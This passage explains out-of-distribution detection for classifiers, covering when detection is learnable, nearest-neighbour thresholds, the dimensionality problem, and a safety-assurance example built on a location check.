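Engineers can also train the classifier with an extra "anything else" category. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly placed bottles and cans in the extra category, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. This approach works when engineers can collect examples that resemble the unfamiliar inputs the classifier will receive.

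### When detection can succeed

No detector can work against every kind of unfamiliar input. *GradPCA* (2025) states a theorem that, for any detector and any source of familiar inputs, some source of unfamiliar inputs makes the detector no better than guessing. If the detector accepts any inputs at all, an unfamiliar source could produce only inputs that it accepts. The detector would then miss all of them, and with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs it would be right at most half the time.

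Real unfamiliar inputs are not chosen to be as hard to detect as possible, so it is useful to ask under what conditions detection can work. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, identify several. They call detection learnable if an algorithm that sees only familiar cases can make the error rate as low as desired by collecting enough of them. The number of cases needed can sometimes be worked out in advance, but in other situations it depends on the source of the familiar cases and has no upper limit.

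| What is true of the two sources | Is detection learnable? | Can the number of cases be fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| They never produce the same input | Not in general | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie within a region of known size |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly, within a known limit | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie within a region of known size |
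| They never overlap, and familiar inputs fill a region without holes or dents, with no probability concentrated on its edge | Yes | Not in general |

An unfamiliar input can look familiar even when the familiar source could never produce it. Suppose the familiar source can produce any number between 0 and 1 except one, and the unfamiliar source always produces that one. No finite collection of familiar numbers shows which number is missing.

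A gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs removes this difficulty. If every unfamiliar input is more than 0.1 from every familiar one, a detector can accept everything within 0.1 of a stored case and reject the rest. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the store grows. This is nearest-neighbour detection with the size of the gap as the threshold.

Smoothness in the density of unfamiliar inputs has a similar effect. If that density is zero wherever familiar inputs occur and can rise only gradually from there, few unfamiliar inputs can lie close to a stored case.

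These results support comparing inputs with stored cases, but the conditions they depend on are hard to meet. Engineers rarely know the size of the gap, and the number of cases required can be enormous. A square with sides of length 1 divides into 100 cells of side 0.1, while a 20-dimensional cube with the same side length divides into 10²⁰. The gap also has to exist in the embeddings. In the three-category network, the embeddings of cat and dog pictures overlapped even though the pictures are different.

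Engineers therefore can't promise that a detector will catch any particular share of unfamiliar inputs. They can make such a promise for some simpler checks, as *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out. In the paper's example, a system is designed for use in Germany, and analysis suggests that half of all cases outside its intended use will occur because the vehicle has left the country. A location check that catches 99% of that half catches at least 49.5% of all cases outside the intended use, whatever the other half are.
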